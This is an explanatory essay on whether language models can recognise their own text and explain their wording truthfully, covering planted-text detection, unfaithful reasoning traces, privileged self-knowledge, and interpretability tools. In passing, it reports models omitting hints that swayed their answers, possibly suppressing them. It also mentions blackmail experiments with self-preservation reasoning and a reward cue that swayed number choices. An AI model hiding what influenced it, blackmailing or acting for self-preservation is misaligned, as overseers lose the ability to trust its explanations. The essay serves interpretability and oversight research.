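Concept injection puts a model into a state that it never encounters in ordinary use. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used only text, so its results are easier to apply to normal conversations.

Wang and colleagues began with 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven ways and kept those to which a model always gave the same answer. Then they planted text arguing for the other option in the model's reasoning, at the start of its answer or in a complete earlier reply. Finally, they asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text and allowed it to answer only "me" or "not me".

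Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of the planted passages that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text appeared. It never flagged text that Wang and colleagues had left alone. In this test, a flag was therefore reliable evidence of planted text, but the absence of a flag was only weak evidence that the model had written the text itself. If half of the conversations contained planted text, the absence of a flag would lower the probability of tampering only from 50% to between 39% and 48%.

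Detection depended heavily on how the question was asked. With the most effective prompt tested, Opus 4.5 recognised 95% of the planted reasoning. Warning models in advance that their text might contain insertions also increased detection, but it led them to disown more unaltered text. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue a conversation containing a planted reply, the models almost never mentioned it.

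Style was one of the main cues. Anthropic's models flagged planted reasoning much more often when a different model had rewritten it, and less often when it imitated the tested model's own replies. The position the text argued for had more influence on whether the model later returned to its usual preference, which it often did without flagging the text as foreign.

Style is more informative in a passage than in a single word because small differences add up. Suppose each token in a 30-token passage is, on average, 20% less likely to come from the model than from the person who wrote it. A single token would reveal almost nothing, but the whole passage would be about 800 times less likely to come from the model than from that person. An investigator who plants one odd word in an otherwise genuine reply gives the model much less evidence that the word isn't its own.

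A model can also recognise another writer's text without using its earlier predictions, as a person might recognise an unfamiliar writing style. Wang and colleagues' experiments measured only behaviour, so they could not distinguish between these two methods. Some cues had nothing to do with wording. In one set of conversations, the software had added hidden formatting tags to replies from GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a sign that the text wasn't its own, and removing them changed how often models said they hadn't written the replies.

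Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled test with 14 models, using the same conversations for every model and replacing some of the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, scoring 0.80 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. But when they asked it about records of programming tasks, it answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful work. Some other models, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim programming work if it had succeeded.

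The preference test produced no false alarms, but Opus 4.5 was judging ordinary answers in its usual style, so the result may not hold for unusual wording. A phrase like "gone tidal" departs from that style even when the model wrote it, so a model that relies on style to recognize its own words could deny writing it. Measuring how often this happens would require asking the model about odd phrases it is known to have written, with the preceding conversation intact.

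## How accurate are models' explanations of what they said?

A model can correctly recognise that it wrote a phrase but give the wrong reason for writing it. Tests that use planted words and passages show only whether the model recognises its own output. To judge its explanation, an investigator needs separate evidence of how the model produced that output. Some of the clearest evidence of this kind comes from a simple addition problem.

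### Carrying the 1

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table in which 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The model answered 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. This differs from the method people learn at school, which is to add the units, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

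When asked how it got the answer, the model said that it had added the ones, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The researchers traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. The explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers and rightly mentions the 6 and the 9, but they found no carrying.

The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, whereas its method of adding develops as training adjusts the network to make better predictions. The same could be true of word choice. A model that has read many discussions of metaphor can learn what a good reason for choosing "tidal" sounds like without learning what made the word likely.

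The tracing method uses a simplified stand-in for the network, so it could have missed a carrying step. The researchers say it gives them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. But they also confirmed the memorised table's role in the model itself. The entry for 6 plus 9 helped the model predict the year 1995 in a journal citation, and when they swapped it for the entry for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

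### Reasons that leave out the hint

Researchers can't trace most outputs in this much detail, but they can add a possible cause to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where the hint had influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning traces acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. The traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation may still omit something that influenced the answer.

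Young tested 12 open models, some of them from early 2026, with the same kinds of hint and 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same traces gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

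This range of acknowledgement rates greatly affects what a reader can conclude when a trace doesn't mention a hint. Suppose there is an even chance that the hint changed the answer, and that the model never credits a hint that had no effect. If the acknowledgement rate is 25%, a trace that omits the hint lowers that chance only to 43%. If the rate is 89.9%, the chance falls to about 9%.

Young also searched for words that acknowledged the hint and found them in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their answers. An answer may also omit the hint because it is shorter than the trace, and a keyword search can count a trace that mentions the hint only to dismiss it. Someone who reads only the answer will still often miss an influence that the trace mentions.

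*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificial, planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely.

### Can a reader use the explanation?

An explanation that leaves something out may still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether models' explanations help an observer predict what they will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guesses how the first would judge a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share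 of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the explanation has provided 5 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 25%.

The scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Every model's explanations were therefore informative on average, but they left most of the predictors' errors uncorrected.

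Some explanations made prediction worse. For each model, about 5–15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The principle therefore can't have decided the first case, even though it sounds like a complete reason.

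These were choices between two options, mostly based on a short list of facts. A model that writes "tidal" could have chosen thousands of other words, and there is no agreed list of what might have influenced its choice.

### Why the control is another model

A model may explain that it judged a patient healthy because she was young. The explanation may be correct, but almost any other model or doctor could have guessed it. Researchers therefore test whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks. A model with privileged access should explain or predict its own behaviour better than a comparable model can.

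The comparison works only if the two models are similar, and the best control is a model that knows almost the same things as the first but behaves slightly differently. A much weaker model might do worse just because it knows less, which would make the first model look introspective even if it isn't. An exact copy wouldn't work because it would have the same introspective access as the first model.

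Suppose model A rates how natural 100 sentences sound, and its ratings have a correlation of 0.7 with the probabilities it gives those sentences. If the ratings match model B's probabilities equally well, they reflect what both models have learned about English. They would be evidence of privileged access only if they matched A's probabilities more closely than B's.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) compared 21 open models' answers about grammar and likely next words with the probabilities the models assigned. A model's answers were no better a guide to its own probabilities than to those of a similar model. The same may be true when someone asks a model whether an odd word it used, such as "tidal", was a natural one for it to use.

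A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), cites a related finding that models predict their own sampling temperature no better than they predict other models'. That is less surprising, because the temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores, so a model can only infer it from the text.

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), however, found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models with the same information. They had no such advantage in predicting whether a hint would sway their answers, and for some properties of long responses they did no better than guessing the most common behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its own answer by simulating it, which would be harder for a long answer. This would involve computing what it would say now, without remembering why it said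 something earlier.

Mayne and colleagues also compared models' explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped predictors more, even when the other models were stronger. But two models can reach the same answer for different reasons, so this is a looser control than training a second model on the first one's behaviour.

In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett and colleagues avoided the problem by training models to make decisions using randomly generated weights for different features, which nobody could guess from the question or from general knowledge. In an invented example, a model choosing flats might learn to give ceiling height three times as much weight as rent. The models reported their weights accurately, and further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about other decisions.

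This is strong evidence that models can know something about themselves that isn't in the text. However, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the models may be reporting stored knowledge of the preference, without monitoring a decision as it happens. A person can similarly know that they prefer high ceilings without remembering what they were thinking when they chose a particular flat.

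Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did about as well as the models, so the labels could be guessed largely from the text even though they came from activations. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would get by always choosing the more common label.

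*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to how they will behave, though performance doesn't readily carry over across tasks or models. The positive results mostly concern what a model would do or tends to prefer. None of them shows that a model can explain why it chose a particular word in an earlier reply.

### Does training improve access or only plausibility?

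If explaining is a separate skill, training might make a model's explanations match its computations more closely. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint. In another task, it predicted the effect of replacing some of its activations. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B to make the same predictions about Qwen3-8B.

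| Model making predictions about Qwen3-8B | Effect of removing a hint | Effect of replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

The figures measure how often the prediction was exactly right. Training accounted for most of the difference, but Qwen still did better than Llama after both had trained on the same examples. A third task was to describe what individual patterns in Llama 3.1 8B's activations represent. The older Llama 3 8B did about as well as Llama 3.1 8B itself, while the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse on most measures. Li and colleagues think a model's performance on this task depends on how similar its activations are to Llama 3.1 8B's.

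Training a model on fixed explanations of its behaviour also changes that behaviour, so the model could learn to give explanations that are out of date. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, used this change to test whether a model was only imitating its examples. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour while also training it to keep behaving as before, but its behaviour still shifted somewhat. Where the old explanation no longer fit the new behaviour, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for exam hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals.

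A model that had only memorised its examples should have favoured the old explanations. Guo and colleagues also copied activations from one prompt into another. Changes that affected the model's answer tended to affect its explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89, which suggests that both draw on the same internal information. When the researchers did not also train the model to keep its old behaviour, its explanations fitted that behaviour better than the new one, and the correlation was only 0.53.

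These results are good evidence that training can make explanations more accurate, not just more plausible, at least for narrow questions about whether a known cue mattered. Results for ordinary conversations are less encouraging. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' replies to real user prompts, then edited the prompts and resampled to find the cause. One model had turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When they changed the phrase to "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

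Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behaviour, and the models improved even on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The training therefore taught them something true about the models' behaviour, but this didn't depend on a model having privileged access to itself.

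The type of question may explain why Li and colleagues found an advantage and Karvonen and colleagues did not. Qwen can predict the answer it would give without a hint by working through the exam question again, whereas Llama has to estimate how Qwen would answer. In ordinary conversations, both models may get most of the useful clues from the text.

Training on open-ended explanations, the kind people usually want, had mixed results. It raised accuracy from 59% to 68% when a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model had to recognise whether a hint had influenced its answer, but didn't help the 8-billion-parameter model. For behaviour from ordinary conversations, training made the explanations more persuasive but not reliable. They helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

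### People who defend a choice they didn't make

People also give reasons that can't have caused their choices. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues ran an experiment on what they called choice blindness. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and explained why they preferred the face they had turned down. Some mentioned details that only that face had.

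This resembles a model's explanation of a planted word. In both cases, the experimenter changes the apparent choice and gets a fluent reason for something the speaker didn't choose. It also shows that people, as well as models, confabulate and can do so without intending to deceive.

The comparison with choice blindness has limits. The people in the experiment had to remember a face they had just seen, while a model can process the whole conversation again. Most people accepted the swapped face, but Claude models usually disowned a planted word. Choice blindness also doesn't explain the addition example, because the model produced 95 itself and still described the wrong method.

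### Which explanations of wording deserve more weight?

Suppose the model's explanation for calling the food bank's rota "tidal" is that the students leave and return each term. If that is right, the model would have used a different image if the number of volunteers had steadily fallen. An investigator can ask the model to confirm that prediction, then change the attendance figures and resample from just before the word. An explanation that can be tested this way deserves more weight than one about rhythm or mood, because the result could show that it is wrong.

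The investigator should count images of coming and going, because "tidal" itself may be too rare to show a change. Explanations can also vary between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so one explanation isn't enough. A correct prediction is useful even if another model could have made it, but it is evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that the original model predicts better than the other model does.

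A model's claim about a habit, such as "I often use images of water", is somewhat more credible than its claim about one moment. Plunkett and colleagues trained models to have certain preferences, and the models could report them, although the preferences concerned decisions rather than vocabulary. An investigator can check the claim about water by counting water images in unrelated conversations.

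A reason that appears in the reasoning trace before the word also deserves more weight than one the model gives afterwards, because only the earlier reason could have influenced the choice. But even an earlier reason may have had no effect. In the blackmail experiments, the statements about self-preservation came before the decision, and removing them made almost no difference.

A model's descriptions of its private process deserve the least weight. If the model says, "I considered 'seasonal' but found it too flat," and neither word appears in its trace, the claim describes what a person might have done, like the claim about carrying the 1. Changing the attendance figures would not confirm it.

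Sometimes the accurate explanation is that nothing in particular led to the word. Karvonen and colleagues excluded cases in which trivial edits changed a character's name from Sarah to Anna, because they didn't expect anyone could predict such changes. Some odd phrases probably have no particular cause either. A model is more credible if it says it had no particular reason for those phrases, and gives reasons only for phrases that respond to changes in the conversation, than if it gives a reason for everything.

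## What can a model's internal states show that questioning cannot?

When a model explains why it called the food bank's rota "tidal", the word and the attendance figures are already in its context. An investigator with access to its activations can examine the point after it processed the figures but before it produced "tidal". If the model represented a recurring cycle at that point, and removing that representation also removes the tidal image, then the word expressed intended content, whatever explanation the model gives afterwards.

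### A rhyme before its line

Lindsey and colleagues have come closest to doing this, by finding the planned word in the rhyme about the carrot and the starving rabbit. A single neuron in a language model is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. The stand-in they used here and for the addition problem therefore replaces the neurons with 30 million components called sparse features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers label a feature by reading texts that activate it. At the end of the poem's first line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

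They then checked the finding in Claude itself by suppressing "rabbit" and injecting, at the line break, a "green" feature from a separate poem. In 25 randomly chosen poems, injecting "green" or "rabbit" made Claude end its line with the injected word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, the change had an effect only when made at the line break.

This fits the working sense of intended content, because the representation was there before the line, the researchers could identify it without seeing the line, and a different representation led to different words. In one published example, after the researchers injected "rabbit", Claude followed "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall" with "Soft and slow like a timid hare". This counts against the sceptical view that the feature is only a delayed tendency to print "rabbit", since such a tendency would not explain "hare".

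Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either the model didn't plan or their features missed the plan. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning, under which a representation must help cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet it in simple cases, as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. A rhyme also gives a model a reason to choose a word in advance, whereas no similar constraint required the review to end a sentence with "tidal".

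### The logit lens and the missing seahorse

Training millions of features is expensive. A much cheaper method, the logit lens, uses parts that the model already has. Nostalgebraist, who later reran Jose's experiment on R1, introduced it in *interpreting GPT*. A model normally scores tokens by comparing its final activations with each token's list of numbers, *u<sub>v</sub>*. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an intermediate layer *ℓ*:

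$$z_v^{(\ell)}=\langle h_\ell,u_v\rangle$$

After the softmax, the result shows which tokens the model would favour if the remaining layers did nothing.

The best-known odd output that this method has helped to explain is assistants' response to requests for a seahorse emoji. No such emoji exists, but when users asked for one in 2025, ChatGPT and other assistants often said it did, produced a fish or a horse, and then kept correcting themselves with more wrong emojis. In *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*, Theia Vogel used the logit lens and found that the intermediate layers appeared to combine "seahorse" with "emoji", just as they might combine "fish" with "emoji" before producing the fish emoji.

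*Is there a seahorse emoji?* quotes Brian Huang's explanation that the model builds the activations needed to output a seahorse emoji. At the last step, it compares them with the tokens in its vocabulary. No token stands for a seahorse emoji, so something similar gets the highest score. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model can process it as a mistake and try again, with the same result.

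Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, argues that this isn't an ordinary hallucination, because the model has an intended output but can't produce it. That explanation is incomplete, since the model also wrongly treats the emoji as real. Vogel suggests that it may have learned this from people who believe the emoji exists, or inferred it from the many sea creatures that do have emojis. Newer models often avoid the mistake. All four that the software company Opper tested in *Is there a sea horse emoji?*, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered no. In another Opper comparison, however, Kimi K2.5 answered that the emoji existed and named the version of the standard that had supposedly introduced it.

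A reader who saw only the output might take the horse emoji for a joke, or the run of emojis for distress, when the model was representing a seahorse throughout. Asking the model would not have helped much, because it wrongly treated the seahorse emoji as real. Still, the word "seahorse" was in the user's request, so its presence in the middle layers could partly reflect the request. To show that the combined representation caused the wrong emoji, an investigator would have to change that representation and see whether a different emoji followed.

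The same caution applies to the logit lens generally. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes its logit-lens readings as suggestive, not causal. In that study, the lens could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese because the two languages share many characters. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) notes that the method suits content that a single token can identify. No single token means "attendance that rises and falls with the university calendar", so an investigator would have to look for "seasonal", "cycle" and similar words.

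### A lens for what the model might say later

The logit lens also works poorly in early layers, where activations don't yet have the form that the final step expects. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens measures how a small change in a layer's activations would, on average, affect the final activations for the current token and later ones:

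$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\geq t$$

Here *t* is the position of the token being examined, *t′* is the same position or a later one, and the average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying an activation by *J<sub>ℓ</sub>* before scoring the tokens gives a list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency to mention something from effects peculiar to one text.

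After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the ending became "morning light". As in the rabbit example, the change affected both the rhyme and the word before it.

They also tested content that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify a spider. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" in the activations changed Sonnet's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, exchanges produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. These are good results for a method that changes only two directions, but an exchange can fail even when the researchers already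 know which content to look for.

The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens may depend on the model. In an informal attempt to reproduce it in two small versions of GPT-2, the Jacobian lens did worse in every comparison. This doesn't refute the results for the Claude models, since GPT-2 is far smaller and older, but an investigator should compare both lenses on the model under test.

### Probes, features and steering measure different things

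A probe is trained on labelled examples. To look for a recurring cycle, an investigator could collect activations from several hundred reviews of seasonal rotas and several hundred reviews of shrinking rotas, then train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If it succeeds on new reviews, the activations contain information that separates the groups, but that information may not be the cycle itself. If the seasonal reviews mention students more often, for example, the probe may have learned to detect mentions of students.

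Sparse features don't require a label in advance, which helps when nobody has guessed the right content. Someone still has to interpret them afterwards, and a feature that responds to rotas, railway timetables and lunar calendars might stand for cycles, schedules or tables of dates. The set of features can also have gaps, so a probe for cycles might find information that no single feature captures.

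Steering adds the pattern for some content to the model's activations, as in concept injection, or subtracts it, to measure the effect. A weak change may do nothing, and a strong one can disrupt the model so much that it stops writing sensibly. If an odd word disappears after steering, that is informative only if the rest of the text remains fluent, because any odd word would disappear if the output became gibberish.

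### Information that is present but unused

A probe or a lens can find information that doesn't affect what the model writes. Ma and Rui, for example, could read rhymes at the line break in models that barely used them there. Gurnee and colleagues found, more surprisingly, that the same representation mattered for one task but not for another.

Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then asked it to identify the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the passage. The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in every task. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French", it identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The representation determined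 what the model reported about the text, but not the language it wrote in.

This matters for follow-up questions because a model could produce its wording from one representation and answer a question about that wording from another. The experiment used only eight passages, and choosing a language is not the same as choosing a metaphor, but the result suggests a specific way that a sincere explanation could be wrong about the cause.

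Some information becomes readable only when a task calls for it. Sonnet can continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires tracking their length. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties in its activations didn't affect where it broke the line. When Sonnet was asked to report a line's length, numbers appeared at many positions, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Similarly, if an investigator finds "cycle" in the activations while the model is answering a question about "tidal", the question may have caused it to appear. Activations from before "tidal" don't have this problem, because later text can't change them.

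Gurnee and colleagues also measured how much of a concept's representation a model can report. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. They then divided each concept's activation pattern into the part that the Jacobian lens could express and the rest. The first part held only about 6–7% of the pattern's variation. When they replaced that part with the corresponding part of another concept's pattern, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the much larger remainder had this effect in only 5%. A model's reports seem to draw on a small part of what it represents. The rest might still affect its wording, and neither the lens nor a question would easily reveal that influence.

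The term "global workspace" in the title comes from a theory of how information becomes available throughout the brain. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences, and these tests don't require taking one.

### Models that describe activations

Lists of tokens can be hard to interpret, so researchers have also used language models to describe activations in sentences. Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, insert an activation into a prompt in place of a word and have the model explain what the activation represents. Activation oracles, introduced in 2025, are instead trained to interpret activations. They learn from examples with known answers to answer questions such as "What language is this text in?" from activations alone.

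A question put to an oracle can suggest an answer, just as a follow-up question to the model can. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a model's reply on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. They used a minimal training recipe, so better-trained oracles may make fewer such mistakes.

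Their own method doesn't ask a question. One model, the verbaliser, receives a single activation *h* and writes a description *z*. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

AR, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activations from the description, so the reconstruction should be less accurate if the description leaves out something important. The trained pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. The reconstruction objective doesn't directly reward true sentences, so the researchers had to test the descriptions in other ways.

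In one test, researchers returned to the carrot poem with Claude Opus 4.6. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, so they edited it to refer to a mouse, changing "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. But this worked only about half the time, and some lines stopped making sense, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited description also contained "mouse", so the change could simply have made that word more likely.

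Another experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a standing instruction indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the difference as before. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often. Since the edit contained none of the numbers, it probably changed something the model used to choose between them. But the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

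The method was most useful when nobody knew what to ask. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggests that the mention of vodka, though an obvious explanation, did not cause the Russian reply. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned the right language well before the switch and almost never mentioned others.

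This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in its original language. Training on these examples had apparently taught the model to look for faint signs of a user's "real" language. The Russian reply therefore reflected a guess about the user that the model did represent internally, though the guess came from a training error. If asked why it replied in Russian, the model might well have cited the vodka.

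### When the reader makes things up

The verbaliser is also a language model, and it can confabulate. In the carrot example, its descriptions quoted a nonexistent earlier line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked its claims about the text that the model had read. They report a substantial rate of false claims, which hardly changed as training continued.

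The verbaliser's claims about themes were more often true than its claims about details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, it correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more often true than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether a particular claim was true. These checks only tested claims about what the text contained. Researchers can't look up what a model represented, so they don't know whether claims about that have the same error rate.

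Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons for preferring these descriptions to a follow-up question. When a model answers a question, it can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, whereas the verbaliser receives only one activation. The answer also depends on the model being honest. These are real advantages, but the verbaliser could still add its own inferences to what the activation contains, and an investigator who reads fifty descriptions of the rota can still pick the one that mentions tides.

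A description can also leave out something important. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail someone, the model sometimes wrote that the scenario seemed artificial. The descriptions suggested this less often than the model's text did, mainly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions at tokens next to the written remark didn't mention it. So if a few descriptions don't mention something, that is weak evidence that the model didn't represent it.

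### A combined test for "tidal"

An investigator can combine these methods to test a single phrase. Suppose the model that wrote "By March the rota had gone tidal" is open, so anyone can read and change its activations.

The investigator first lists candidate contents, here a regular cycle, overcrowding and a slow decline, with a set of words for each. The sets should leave out "tidal" and "tide", because a direction that promotes "tidal" would show only that the model was about to write the word, and removing that direction would trivially remove the word. The sets should also include words from other languages. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), Chinese, Japanese and German terms dominated the logit lens's top 100 tokens, so English words alone would have missed most of the signal.

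The next step is to read the activations between the attendance figures and the word "tidal". The investigator can use a lens to check for the listed words, and a verbaliser may suggest content that isn't on the list. The same tools should also be tried on a text that certainly contains the content, such as a review that discusses seasonal cycles at length. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* includes a check of this kind. The lens showed no trace of a trained behaviour involving fish and poison in activations from neutral prompts, but it showed 10 matching tokens in activations that had to contain the behaviour. Without the second result, the first could simply mean that the lens can't detect the behaviour. For the rota, activations from a copy of the conversation with steadily falling attendance should show less of the cycle.

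If "cycle" appears before "tidal", the investigator suppresses it and has the model rewrite the sentence many times. Suppressing an unrelated content, such as colour, with equal strength shows how much any disturbance would matter. The results might look like this, with invented counts:

| Change to the activations | Images of coming and going | Sentences rated fluent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
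| Cycle suppressed | 12 of 200 | 190 of 200 |
| Colour suppressed | 57 of 200 | 191 of 200 |

The judge should again work blind. These counts would be strong evidence that a represented cycle helped cause the imagery. If only 90 of the 200 sentences had stayed fluent with the cycle suppressed, the fall from 60 to 12 could have come from general damage. If "tidal" kept appearing when other images of recurrence vanished, the word would look more like a habit.

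A further check is to replace the cycle with a slow decline. If the model then writes that the rota had "withered" or "drained away", changing the content has changed the image, as changing "fight" to "light" changed the couplet.

The investigator compares the result with the model's own account only after this test. In a separate branch with unaltered activations, the model answers a neutral question about "tidal". If suppressing the cycle made a difference and the model describes a regular cycle, its explanation agrees with the evidence from its activations. If it instead says that the volunteers felt overwhelmed, the word expressed intended content but the explanation was wrong. If the model describes a cycle even though suppressing it made no difference, it probably inferred that meaning from the sentence and the figures.

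Agreement doesn't prove that the model's explanation draws on its earlier state. The investigator can test this by keeping the text the same and suppressing the cycle only while the model processes "By March the rota had gone", leaving the attendance figures alone. Concept injection in the "bread" experiment likewise changed the internal state without changing the text. If suppressing the cycle changes the explanation, the explanation depends on that earlier state. If the explanation stays the same, the model may be working out the answer from the figures, in which case the explanation is correct but not introspective.

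### What the test can miss

Most people can't run this test on the models they use, because companies don't give them access to the activations of leading closed models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained verbalisers for several open models, but training one takes a lot of computing power. The main stage of training for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. A result from an open model is also weak evidence of why Claude or ChatGPT produced a word, even if the open model produced the same one.

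The test also works best for contents that people can already name. The standard Jacobian lens is limited to concepts that correspond to single tokens, and a verbaliser can describe only what language can express and what it has learned to put into words. An invented word such as "mournware" may be interesting because no existing word means quite the same thing. The lens might then show "grief", "files" and "keep" without showing how they fit together. Machine-only synonyms, such as "lack" for short answers, are similarly difficult because the right label may look wrong to a person. Steering with an unlabelled pattern can show that the pattern changes the wording, but it won't explain what the wording means.

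Several contents can also be active at once. "Rabbit" and "habit" were both available before the line about hunger, and "tidal" could draw on the return of the students, the crowding in term and the fact that nobody can prevent either. Suppressing one of these three might leave "tidal" in place because the others still support it, so a content that did contribute could appear not to have. Suppressing all three would be more likely to remove the word but would also disturb more of the model's processing. The investigator could test each content alone and then in pairs, but this would require more comparisons and create more chances of a misleading result.

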